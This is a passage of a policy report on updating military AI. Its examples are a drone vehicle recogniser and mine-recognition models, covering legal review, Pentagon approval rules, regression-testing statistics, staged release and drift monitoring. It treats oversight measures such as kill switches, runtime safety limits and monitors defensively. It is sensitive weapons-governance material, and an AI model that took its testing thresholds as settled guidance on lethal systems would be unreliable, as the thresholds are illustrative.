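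### The stricter standard in civil aviation

Civil aviation has been more cautious about systems that learn in use. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that have finished learning before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap treats AI that has already learned and AI that is still learning as different safety problems.

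The reason lies in how little risk passengers accept. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard for commercial aircraft, under which a dangerous failure must be "extremely improbable", or no more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone can't prove this. To be 95% confident that a failure is rarer than that, a fleet would have to fly about 3 billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years:

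3,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 3,000) = 1,000

Engineers therefore rely heavily on analysing the design, and that analysis loses its value if the design changes in flight.

This reasoning holds for a military drone's flight controls, because the drone can fall on people just as an airliner can. An air force has good grounds for keeping those controls frozen, or for putting a runtime limit around any part that learns. But the reasoning doesn't apply to the recogniser, because a model that gets 5 vehicles in 100 wrong falls far short of the aviation standard and needs an analyst to catch its mistakes. Waiting is also more dangerous in war. An airline can usually keep flying with last year's software, while a unit with last year's recogniser may miss the vehicles that are about to attack it.

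Civil methods also depend on describing the operating conditions in advance. Richard and colleagues note that makers of self-driving cars can list the weather, road types and speeds they have designed a car for, but doubt that anyone can do the same for military command, where an opponent is working to create conditions that are not on the list. An army can still list the conditions it has tested, as long as it does not treat the list as a forecast of what the enemy will do.

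### A change plan for the drone recogniser

For the recogniser, checked releases are the best of the four options. The unit needs updates, but a two-week cycle is fast enough that it need not take the risk of learning in flight. The army could write its plan as follows.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| What may vary | The model's parameters, through retraining on new footage; the display cut-off, within a range that testers have tried |
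| What may not vary | The list of vehicle types; the analyst's check of every mark; the rule that marks go only to analysts; the ban on learning in flight; the switch that turns the marks off |
| Pass marks for each release | At least 94% in the open, 87% among trees and 97% of ambulances flagged, on images the developer has never seen |
| When to go back to the last version | Confirmed results fall below a pass mark; analysts find a repeated error that the last version did not make; marks become too numerous for analysts to check |
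| Who decides | The unit's duty officer, within an hour of a report; analysts may turn off the marks at once |

The pass marks stay the same from one release to the next. A version that scored 95% in the open and 92% among trees would pass, even though it was worse in the open than version 1. If successive updates each lost half a point on ambulances, the third would fail, because the rate would have dropped from the original 98% to 96.5%.

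A unit that goes back to an earlier version must also restore that version's cut-off. Two models can give the same truck different scores, so a cut-off set for the new model may not suit the old one, and nobody has tested the two together. An agent would be harder to restore because its memory would have to be restored too. Richard and colleagues report that outdated and corrected memories can coexist, and that current systems have difficulty carrying a correction through once several agents have shared the information.

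Under the plan, an officer decides whether to return to the old version, because an automatic rule would be easy to exploit. If three false marks in an hour always brought back the old version, the enemy could put out three decoys and then move the vehicles that only the new version recognises. Returning to the old version may not help if the enemy has found a disguise that fools both. In that case, the unit should turn off the marks and have its analysts watch plain video until the developers have a better model.

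The plan has no passing score for snow because nobody has measured how version 1 performs there. The unit should keep the marks turned off over snow-covered ground until testers have filmed enough vehicles there to set a passing score.

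## Deciding when a change needs new approval or legal review

The army's change plan lets it field a new version of the recogniser after a short check if the version meets the pass marks. For a change outside the plan, the army has to decide whether the system needs new approval and whether it needs a new legal review. The answers can differ because officials may reject a lawful system that performs badly, and even a system that performs well may be unlawful to use in a crowded town.

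### What Article 36 covers

The main treaty rule on legal review is Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to the text in the ICRC's casebook, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

That phrase lets reviewers approve a weapon for some circumstances and not others. For example, they might find it lawful to attack vehicles that a recogniser has identified in open country, but not in a town. *Artificial intelligence and the article 36 legal review* argues that a review can also help inform commanders how to use complex technology lawfully. This is especially useful for a system that changes, because a unit can check each new version and location against the conditions in the legal opinion.

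Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. The United States has not joined, and lawyers don't generally regard the article as customary law, as two US Army officers note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. But the Pentagon was reviewing weapons before the protocol existed, and its own policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon.

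Few of the states bound by Article 36 are known to carry out reviews. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, calls the article's implementation poor. A compendium of national procedures by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) covered nine countries, including Britain and the United States. Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review method or require states to publish the results.

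The protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method" either. Lawyers disagree about whether a state must review software that only advises people, as the recogniser does on an unarmed drone. The army would be wise to review the recogniser anyway, because its marks influence which vehicles people attack.

Under the ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, an existing weapon counts as "new" if a modification alters its function. States known to conduct reviews generally agree, at least when the modification could matter legally. The US Army has a similar rule. According to the Lieber Institute article, if soldiers substantially change a fielded system's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and the Army's central legal office must review the system again.

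### Why trained models strain the rule

This rule is fairly easy to apply to a bigger warhead but harder to apply to a retrained model. Retraining leaves the hardware unchanged, yet it may change which objects a weapon attacks. American reviewers traditionally ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering by design, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. Retraining has no bearing on suffering or prohibited categories, and a model that mistakes 5 civilian lorries in 100 for military trucks is probably not "inherently" indiscriminate.

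William Boothby, a former lawyer for Britain's Royal Air Force, argues that reviewers of a weapon that chooses its own targets must also consider whether the technology, used as intended, allows the attacker to obey the rules on targeting. On that view, an update that raises the model's error rate could change the legal conclusion. No treaty sets a maximum error rate, but some lawyers would require a machine to do at least as well as a trained person, a standard that reviewers can test.

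The enemy can also force an update at short notice. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy put tyres on its tanks and friendly sensors no longer recognised them. The Lieber Institute article says such updates may have to reach the field within hours. A model retrained to recognise tanks covered in tyres might mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank, and a lawyer with a few hours to review the update would have little evidence to judge whether it would.

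Online learning is even harder to review, because the model keeps changing after the review. An armed drone that learns in flight may attack using a version of its model that no lawyer has reviewed.

### What lawyers have proposed

One answer is to review every significant change, as the US Army's rule requires. Apart from the difficulty of judging significance before testing, there may not be enough lawyers. An army with 40 systems, each updated every two weeks, would have 1,040 updates a year to sort:

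40 × 26 = 1,040

A Lieber Institute paper calls the Army's central process a single point of failure. Among other changes, it suggests reviewing a base system once and letting lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it. This would be faster, but those lawyers would be advising the commander who wants the update, and lawyers in two theatres might reach different conclusions about the same version.

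Other scholars, including James Farrant and Christopher Ford (2017), favour legal reviews that continue after deployment. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi describe growing support for evaluating learning systems while they operate, with developers reporting the systems' performance to regulators. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) suggests automatic continuing reviews, plus a further review when new evidence of harm appears.

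The trouble is that the treaty rule is meant to prevent unlawful use. If lawyers look at a learning weapon once a month, it may have been attacking for weeks on the basis of something it learned the day after their last visit. Each review must therefore cover everything the weapon could learn before the next one. Suppose an armed drone recognises 98% of ambulances, the legal opinion requires 97%, and the designers can guarantee that learning never costs more than 0.1 percentage points per flight. The next review would be due within ten flights:

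(98 − 97) ÷ 0.1 = 10

Designers can't usually give such a guarantee. They can limit how much the model's parameters change in one flight, but a small change in the parameters may cause a large change in how many ambulances the model misses.

Boothby would review the learning process and its limits. He accepts a weapon that learns to detect civilians more reliably, but not one that loosens limits reflecting targeting law. For cases in between, he wants tests to establish whether every possible outcome of the learning would comply. Such testing is practical for a single brightness setting but not for many interacting settings.

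The strictest approach is to refuse approval when nobody can foresee a weapon's effects. The ICRC's position on unpredictable autonomous weapons tends to support this, and Article 36 argues that national reviews alone can't resolve the concerns about these weapons. Refusal suits systems with open-ended learning, but it is harder to apply to other systems because foreseeability is a matter of degree.

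Some states have also reportedly moved away from writing predictability into international rules. In *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, Xinhua correspondent Tan Jingjing (2026) relays a Washington Post report on the last day of the UN talks in September. American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several provisions deleted, including one on operating "predictably" and "reliably" and another on human review of AI-identified targets before a strike.

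For systems that change through checked releases, the most workable approach is for lawyers to issue an opinion in advance that lists the approved vehicle types and kinds of place and the highest acceptable error rates. Only a release outside those limits would need a new opinion. This works only if the limits cover the mistakes that matter legally, so lawyers need to help choose what the testers measure.

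### When the Pentagon requires senior review

The United States requires a policy approval in addition to legal review. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode, unless they fall under one of four exemptions. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve it before fielding.

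The Department of Defense exempts the following:

| Exempt weapon | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | No mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons |
| Defences for bases with people on them, and for crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | An operator supervises; targets are equipment, not people; the attack is urgent or too large to handle otherwise |
| Defences for deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises; targets are equipment |
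| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as some jammers | Targets are equipment |

Programmes should document why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, new in 2023, is broad. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them because tanks count as equipment, even though they usually have people inside.

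Under the directive, a weapon that has already passed senior review needs both approvals again if changes make it "substantially differ" from the approved version and take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. The directive lists five kinds of change that can do this, which are changes to the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the countermeasures the Pentagon expects from an enemy. An existing weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification also needs senior review unless it is exempt.

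Whether an update needs new approval therefore depends largely on how officials worded the original approval. If they approved a weapon for use against one model of tank, a new version that attacks armoured personnel carriers clearly goes beyond that approval. If they approved it for use against "armoured vehicles", the same update might not. The first approval point, before formal development, also fits software poorly. For smaller programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, but a model that developers retrain every fortnight has no such review before each update. A weapon that learns in flight passes neither approval point after fielding, so officials would have to judge in advance everything it might learn.

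In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The weapon still needs a separate legal review. The directive doesn't set an expiry date for waivers or require the waived reviews to take place once the emergency is over. It would be better if waivers lapsed after a fixed period, because a weapon rushed into service is likely to need many corrections.

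### What is known about its use

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or the Pentagon may have granted waivers. The review also starts late. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, explained in 2023 that the directive doesn't cover early research and field experiments, and that the most advanced autonomous programmes were at that stage.

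Since the 2023 revision, officials have declined to discuss particular weapons. In August 2023 a senior Pentagon expert said "We have started that process" but added that the details were classified, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still largely unforthcoming. It covered a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego, who warned that weakening the reviews in a hurried rewrite of the policy could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

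The Congressional Research Service notes that officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress receives an annual report on approvals and deployments, so its members may know more. The public can't tell whether an update has ever led officials to reopen an approval, or how large a difference they consider "substantial".

### Many small changes

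Small changes can add up in an analyst's workload as well as in accuracy, where the ambulance example showed the problem. Suppose the recogniser initially produces 40 marks an hour, which gives its analyst 90 seconds to check each one. Five updates in a row then raise the number of marks by 20% each:

40 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 100

The analyst now has 36 seconds per mark. If the army requires new approval only when a release produces over 30% more marks than the one before, none of these updates needs it. If it instead compares each release with the approved version, the second update needs approval because the number of marks has risen by 44%.

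The Pentagon's rule on senior review rightly compares a modified weapon with the one that officials approved. To compare them fairly, the army should keep version 1 and run it on the same recent video as the new version. Otherwise it can't tell whether the extra marks come from the software or from busier roads.

Even this comparison can miss the combined effect of different kinds of change. The army might lower the display cut-off, connect a new data feed and shorten the analysts' shifts, with each change inside its own limit. The army therefore also needs to review the whole system on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year or after every 13 releases, whichever comes first. If officials approve the current version, it becomes the new baseline. The system may still change a lot over several years, but someone has to review and accept each stage.

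### A sequence of questions

The army could put these questions to every proposed change, in this order:

1. Does the change give the system a new role, or take away a decision that a person used to make? If so, treat it as a new system and obtain legal review and approval before developing it further.
2. Does it add types of target, or extend use to missions, places or enemy countermeasures outside the existing approval? If so, obtain a legal opinion and approval for the wider scope.
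3. Does the new version miss a pass mark, or do worse than the approved version by more than the agreed margin? If so, fix it or ask officials and lawyers whether they will accept the worse result.
4. Has the date for a full review arrived? If so, complete that review before fielding further updates.
5. If every answer so far is no, field the version under the existing approval and record the answers.

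Staff can answer the questions about roles and scope in minutes, before anyone spends money on tests. The person answering should not work for the developer, who has an interest in answering no every time. American programmes that are unsure whether they need senior review can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of Pentagon officials that the 2023 directive set up to give this advice. A unit should also ask the question about scope when it moves to a new front, even if the software has not changed.

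Suppose the developer first adds 3,000 images of a military truck that the recogniser already knows. The role, the vehicle types and the places stay the same, so the update goes straight to testing. The new version finds 96% of these trucks, up from 90%, but it also mislabels 5% of civilian lorries as military trucks, up from 2%. In a district with 20 military trucks and 300 civilian lorries, the results would be:

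| | Military trucks found | Lorries mislabelled | Share of "military truck" labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18 | 6 | 75% |
| New version | 19 | 15 | 56% |

The new version would correctly identify about one more truck but wrongly label nine more lorries, so the army should reject it, even though adding images of a known vehicle sounds harmless. The change plan had no pass mark for mislabelled lorries, and the army should add one. If the new images showed the truck under unfamiliar netting and the recogniser were part of an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review, officials would also have to ask whether the netting was a countermeasure outside the original approval.

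Next, the developer proposes a new class, pickup trucks with mounted guns. The change plan forbids additions to the list of vehicle types, so this needs new approval. It also needs a legal opinion, because civilians drive the same pickups and the gun may be only a few pixels wide in the video. On an American semi-autonomous drone, the update would require legal review but not senior review. In an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review, a new kind of target could require new approval at both points. A new class for school buses would be easier to justify, since it would help analysts avoid harming civilians, but the army would still have to test whether adding it made the system worse at recognizing the other classes.

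Finally, the army wants the recogniser to cue an armed drone instead of only advising an analyst. This change calls for the most thorough review of the three because it gives the system a new role, even though the model itself might stay the same. Under the American directive, if the armed drone points its camera at the vehicle and an operator decides whether to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review, though it still needs testing and legal review. If the cue leads to an attack without that decision, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

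Harder cases fall between these two. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to find it. The directive's glossary rules out a whole class of target, so "any tank" is too broad. Noah Tan describes drones launched at a formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and Tan finds it unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them individually. If the army's armed drone would do that, the army should treat it as autonomous and seek senior review, because its recogniser would determine which tanks belonged to the group the operator chose.

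## Retesting an updated system before release

An update that stays within the existing approval still has to pass a test before units receive it. Testers can't try everything a trained model might encounter, and comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible for many AI components", according to slides on the Pentagon's guide to testing AI presented by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Testers therefore have to work from samples, and the sample size determines which faults they are likely to find. They have to repeat this testing every two weeks for the drone recogniser.

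### The baseline and the test cases

The army starts by storing version 1 so that it can rerun that version on recent footage. It keeps the model file, the display cut-off, the surrounding software, the test images with their correct labels, and the score in each setting.

Testers then choose the test cases. They need a separate group of cases for each result that has a pass mark, such as ambulances or vehicles among trees, because a good average can hide a bad result in one group. Lorries also need a group after the update that mislabelled civilian ones. Testers should also add every serious error that analysts report from the field, so that a fault the developer fixed in version 9 can't return unnoticed in version 15.

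Small groups of test cases give unreliable results. The change plan requires each version to flag at least 97% of ambulances, so in a test with 200 ambulances, a version may miss up to six. A version whose true rate is 95% would still pass about 12% of the time by luck, and one whose true rate is 98% would fail about 11% of the time.

The test also overstates performance if the developer has trained on the test images, which can easily happen by accident with video. A drone circling a truck records hundreds of nearly identical frames. If the developer shuffles all the frames and sets some aside for testing, the model will have trained on near-copies of many test images. Suppose 30% of the test images have such near-copies, and the model gets all of those right but only 90% of the others:

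0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 90% = 93%

The test then overstates the model's accuracy by three points. Developers can prevent this by separating the footage by flight and place instead of by frame.

Reusing a test set also leaks information about it, but more slowly. Suppose the developer trains ten candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 93%, tests them all on the same 400 images, and submits the one with the best score. If the candidates make independent errors, that best score will average about 95%, with the extra two points due to luck. The army should therefore keep one fixed set of images that the developer never sees, and film a fresh set for every release. If scores rise on the fixed set but not on fresh footage, the fixed set has probably leaked.

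### Regression tests

Testers now run the new version, the version in use and version 1, and look for anything that has become worse. They first have to decide how large a fall they want to detect. Suppose they care about a fall from 95% to 93%. They accept a 5% risk of rejecting a version that is as good as the old one, and they want an 80% chance of catching one that is truly two points worse. If each version gets its own sample of vehicles, the standard formula gives:

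(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,740 vehicles per version

The first bracket comes from the normal distribution and reflects the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The second measures the random variation in the two scores. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, small falls take far more vehicles to detect.

| True fall | Vehicles needed per version |
|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | about 6,400 |
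| 95% to 93% | about 1,740 |
| 95% to 90% | about 340 |
| 95% to 85% | about 110 |

Comparing each version with version 1, as well as with the last release, also makes gradual losses easier to detect. If the army allows each version to score one percentage point below the one before, ten updates can take the recogniser from 95% to 85%. Testers would need about 6,400 vehicles per version to detect the first one-point drop, but only about 110 per version to detect the full ten-point drop.

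Running both versions on the same vehicles saves work, because only the vehicles on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose the new version is wrong and the old one right on 4% of all vehicles, and the reverse is true on 2%. Accuracy again falls by two points, but about 930 vehicles are enough to detect the fall. At that sample size, 26 releases a year would still require labelling roughly 24,000 new vehicles.

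An 80% chance of catching a bad update sounds high, but it applies to each update separately. If five updates are truly two points worse, the chance that at least one of them passes is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

With about 3,050 vehicles per version in separate samples, testers would have a 95% chance of catching each bad update, and the chance of missing at least one would fall from 67% to 23%. Testers may also reject good updates. If all 26 updates in a year are exactly as good as the old version, the chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%.

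People who want the update will be tempted to rerun a failed test. A version that is truly two points worse has a 20% chance of passing one test, but nearly a 50% chance of passing at least one of three tests on fresh samples. The army should allow a retest only for a stated reason, such as a batch of wrongly labelled images, and should then count the new result whatever it is.

Chance also affects training. Developers usually set a model's starting values at random and show it the examples in random order, so two training runs on the same footage produce different models. If three runs score 91%, 92% and 94% among trees, a gain of one point over the old version is weak evidence that the new footage helped. Testers should examine the exact model file that the drones will use, because a score from another run doesn't apply to it.

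An AI agent can also give different answers from one run to the next even when its model has not changed. If a planning agent proposes an unlawful strike in one run out of ten, a single trial has a 10% chance of revealing the fault. Running the same task 29 times raises that chance to 95%.

### Testing safety features separately

A new version can score better than the old one while breaking the switch that turns its marks off, for example because the larger model overloads the computer that handles the command. Testers therefore have to test the switch on its own. If it really failed once in 1,000 uses, the chance of 2,995 successes in a row would be:

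0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 5%

If the switch works in 2,995 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Repeating the test for 26 updates a year takes 77,870 trials. A computer that tries the switch every ten seconds can finish one set in a little over eight hours, so testers can run it overnight. They should vary the conditions, because they learn little about a busy computer from 2,995 trials on an idle one.

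If the switch fails and the developer fixes it, the testers restart the trial count from zero because they now have a different system. If they instead leave the system unchanged and attribute the failure to chance, they need about 4,740 trials with no second failure to support the same claim.

Helmer and colleagues observe that testers of AI usually rely on massive numbers of tests, but that for most systems they might get tens of human participants at best. If 30 analysts each notice a fault and turn off the marks in time, the result rules out only failure rates above about 10%. The army should therefore avoid depending on an analyst's quick reaction for anything that must almost never fail.

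### New conditions and simulation

The army still has no pass mark for snow and must collect new test cases before it can set one. Since real footage is scarce, testers might generate thousands of images of vehicles in simulated snow, but a simulator contains only the effects its builders put in. They may have left out the glare of low sun on ice or the tracks that make a parked truck easy to see.

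Testers can check how far to trust the simulator by comparing its results with real ones. Suppose the recogniser correctly identifies 90% of simulated vehicles and 24 of the 30 real ones the unit has filmed. The real result, 80%, is consistent with a true rate between about 61% and 92%, so testers can't yet tell whether the simulator overstates the model's accuracy. Until they have more real footage, they should use the simulator to find faults, not to approve a version for release.

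Simulating the enemy is even harder, because an opponent who learns how the system works will change tactics. Helmer and colleagues add that there is not yet a validated way to simulate how people and machines interact, so testers also need trials with real analysts.

### An operational sample and a staged release

In the operational sample, analysts from the unit use the new version under realistic time pressure. Helmer and colleagues warn that a system that is 95% reliable may perform worse than one that is 90% reliable if people find its errors harder to correct. For example, if analysts correct 20% of the 95% reliable system's errors, 4% of vehicles are still marked wrong. If they correct 70% of the 90% reliable system's errors, only 3% are. Analysts can also overrule correct marks, so testers need to count both the errors analysts fix and the errors they introduce.

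The army can first run the new version in the background on live video, while analysts see only the old version's marks. Testers then examine the cases where the two versions disagree. This uses more computing power but puts nobody at risk, and it tests the new version on current weather and enemy activity.

After that, the army releases the version in stages. Suppose it has 60 drones that each film 200 vehicles a day, and it updates six of them first. They film 1,200 vehicles in a day. A fault that affects one vehicle in 500 has a 91% chance of appearing at least once in that time:

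1 − 0.998¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 91%

Somebody has to recognise the fault when it appears, and that depends on the army's monitoring. The six drones should also cover the range of terrain, because flights over open fields can't reveal a problem that occurs only among trees.

In wooded country, the updated model makes 22 fewer errors per 1,000 vehicles than the old one, so keeping the other 54 drones on the old model during the first stage causes about 240 extra errors in a day, or about 1,660 in a week. A first stage of a day or two seems right for an ordinary update, and a longer one for an update that adds a vehicle type or changes how the marks look.

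Finally, the army keeps the old version and its cut-off ready on every drone and practises going back to them. Under the change plan, the duty officer has an hour to decide whether to return to the old version, but a quick decision helps little if reinstalling it takes a day. Testers should also use the rehearsal to check, while only six drones are affected, whether the new version has converted stored data into a format that the old one can't read.

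### New software between flights on the X-62A

Engineers have changed AI software between flights on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that Singletary and colleagues used to test their runtime limit, since 2022. AI programs flew the aircraft on 12 test flights from 1 to 16 December that year. Some fought a simulated opponent at long range, and others dogfought simulated AI opponents. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, engineers could switch programs aboard the aircraft in minutes, and one team could update a program from flight data and fly it again within hours.

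An official on that team credited the aircraft's "safety trips". The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes these as limits that prevent collisions, unsafe manoeuvres and some uses of weapons. They apply while the program is running, so the engineers could try each new program without first proving it safe.

The dogfighting project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and its testing continued into 2024, according to The War Zone. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across those flights, an average of about 4,800 per flight. The engineers worked quickly, but the line count doesn't measure how much the aircraft's behaviour changed, because retraining can alter a model's behaviour without any change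 to the code, and even a rewrite of thousands of lines can leave behaviour the same.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the team increased the risk in steps, from software simulation to simulation with real hardware and then to live flight. Against a crewed F-16, the AI flew defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

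That result is encouraging for the method, but it is weaker evidence about any one version of the software, because engineers reprogrammed the AI almost daily. If the software changes after each of 21 safe flights, testers have only one flight's worth of evidence for each version. In 2024 the Test Pilot School's commandant said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for flight-critical systems.

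*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* also criticised the X-62A's tests for leaving out real sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since begun testing with real sensors. In April 2026, an AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept an airborne target, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* identifies the target as a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts over eight flights.

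Even if all 27 attempts succeeded with the same software, a program that fails one time in ten would have about a 6% chance of doing the same. A parallel project in April tested stricter safety rules and another company's AI program on the aircraft. The ground tests for the two projects took up to three months, so the quick changes in the air depended on much slower preparation. The Air Force plans to add a radar next.

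Engineers have also studied the difference between simulation and flight. Lockheed Martin trained a missile-evasion AI program on billions of simulated missions, and student test pilots then flew it through more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). Monitoring software compared the program's behaviour in the air and in the simulator. An army could test the recogniser in a similar way by filming real vehicles in scenes that match the simulated ones.

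### Retraining mine recognition

The US Navy's Project AMMO updates the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines, mostly in sonar images. The Navy runs it with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. ExecutiveBiz reports that the unit hired five companies in autumn 2022 to build prototype tools for changing, tracking and redeploying the models, and later moved all five into production. At an exercise in autumn 2023, the Navy cut the time for a model update by 97%, from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*.

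Domino Data Lab, one of the five companies, gives somewhat different numbers. Its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs* reports that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days, and deployment to the drones from 6 months to 6 days. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, an update takes 12 days instead of 18 months. It isn't clear how much of the time saved came from faster training and how much from shorter tests or less paperwork.

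The project has grown quickly. *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (Axios, 2025) describes an award that extended the work beyond mines. In April 2026 the Navy gave Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, as it prepared to use the technology against Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026) quotes the company's chief operating officer as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week rather than a year.

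These figures measure speed, and the public accounts don't report how many mines the retrained models miss. An official at the Defense Innovation Unit told gCaptain that the project had helped halve the time needed to search the sea floor. Search time matters more to a ship's captain, but a faster search is an improvement only if it finds as many mines.

To show with 95% confidence that a new model misses fewer than 1 in 20 mines, the Navy would need to test it on 59 mines, and the model would have to find them all. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 100 would take 299 mines, again with no misses. If the Navy has only a few examples of a new Iranian mine, it could lay dummies of the same shape on different kinds of sea floor. That would take longer than retraining the model, but ships will rely on the result when they sail through a channel the drones have marked as clear.

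### The Pentagon's software procedures of September 2026

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets procedures for nearly all Pentagon software. It excludes research and early prototypes until they enter acquisition or operational use. If the army with the recogniser were American, the instruction would apply even while the model was used only on unarmed drones, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover.

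For each AI capability, programmes must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring the benchmarks in operation. They must also test software against requirements that include rollback and recovery. Harper (2026) notes in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions.

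Much like the British ministry, the department wants teams to test continuously and not treat testing as a "final gate". But a benchmark that every version must meet before deployment is still a gate, and a recogniser benefits from having one. The instruction also calls for automated feedback with every code change. Retraining may not change any code, so programmes should set up their tools to treat a new model file as a code change and start the tests automatically.

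Developmental and operational testers must share test events but evaluate the data separately. Engineers could use a flight over woodland to learn why the recogniser misses vehicles, while operational testers use the same flight to judge whether analysts can still do their job. Operational testers must also accept automated test results and field data as evidence, provided these are realistic enough. This could save a lot of time in a two-week cycle.

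The instruction sets no sample sizes or maximum error rates. A team could choose 95% accuracy as its benchmark and test the system on only 100 vehicles, which leaves a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Programmes are also supposed to delegate decisions to the lowest practical level, so the people who choose the benchmark may also be under pressure to deliver the update. The operational test director could fix this by setting minimum sample sizes for each level of risk and letting teams choose their test methods.

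## Monitoring a changing system in service

Because release tests cover only a sample of conditions, the army has to keep measuring the recogniser's performance in the field. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) requires American programmes to write a monitoring plan and set criteria for when to run new operational tests after fielding. Testers must also "enable timely detection of data drift", but the manual doesn't define "timely". It also doesn't yet cover generative AI. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that, without standard criteria for detecting drift, programme offices can't be sure when falling performance calls for formal action.

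### What the army can watch

Inputs are the quickest thing to monitor. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes monitoring software that compares recent data with a reference set, often the current model's training data, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. When the unit with the drones moved into wooded country, the share of vehicles standing among trees rose from 20% to 60%. A day's footage would show this change, even if nobody knew whether any of the labels were right.

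Input monitoring can't detect a change in the right answers if the images stay the same. Better engineering can't remove this limit, because any figure calculated from the images alone depends only on the images, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out. For example, if an enemy starts moving rockets in civilian trucks, the drones film the same kinds of truck as before, and the monitor has nothing to detect.

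False alarms are the opposite problem. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 input features of a classifier for mental-health data. Some features crossed the alarm line by chance before any drift began, and later alerts did not follow the size of the drift. Meanwhile the classifier's precision, the share of its positive results that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. If 22 independent checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm on a given day, at least one will go off on 68% of days:

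1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends treating monitoring as formal hypothesis testing, with a correction for running many monitors at once. The correction reduces false alarms but makes each monitor slower to react. According to research cited in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), many practical detectors fail without giving any sign. The army should therefore test the monitors too, for example by giving them snowy footage to see whether an alarm sounds.

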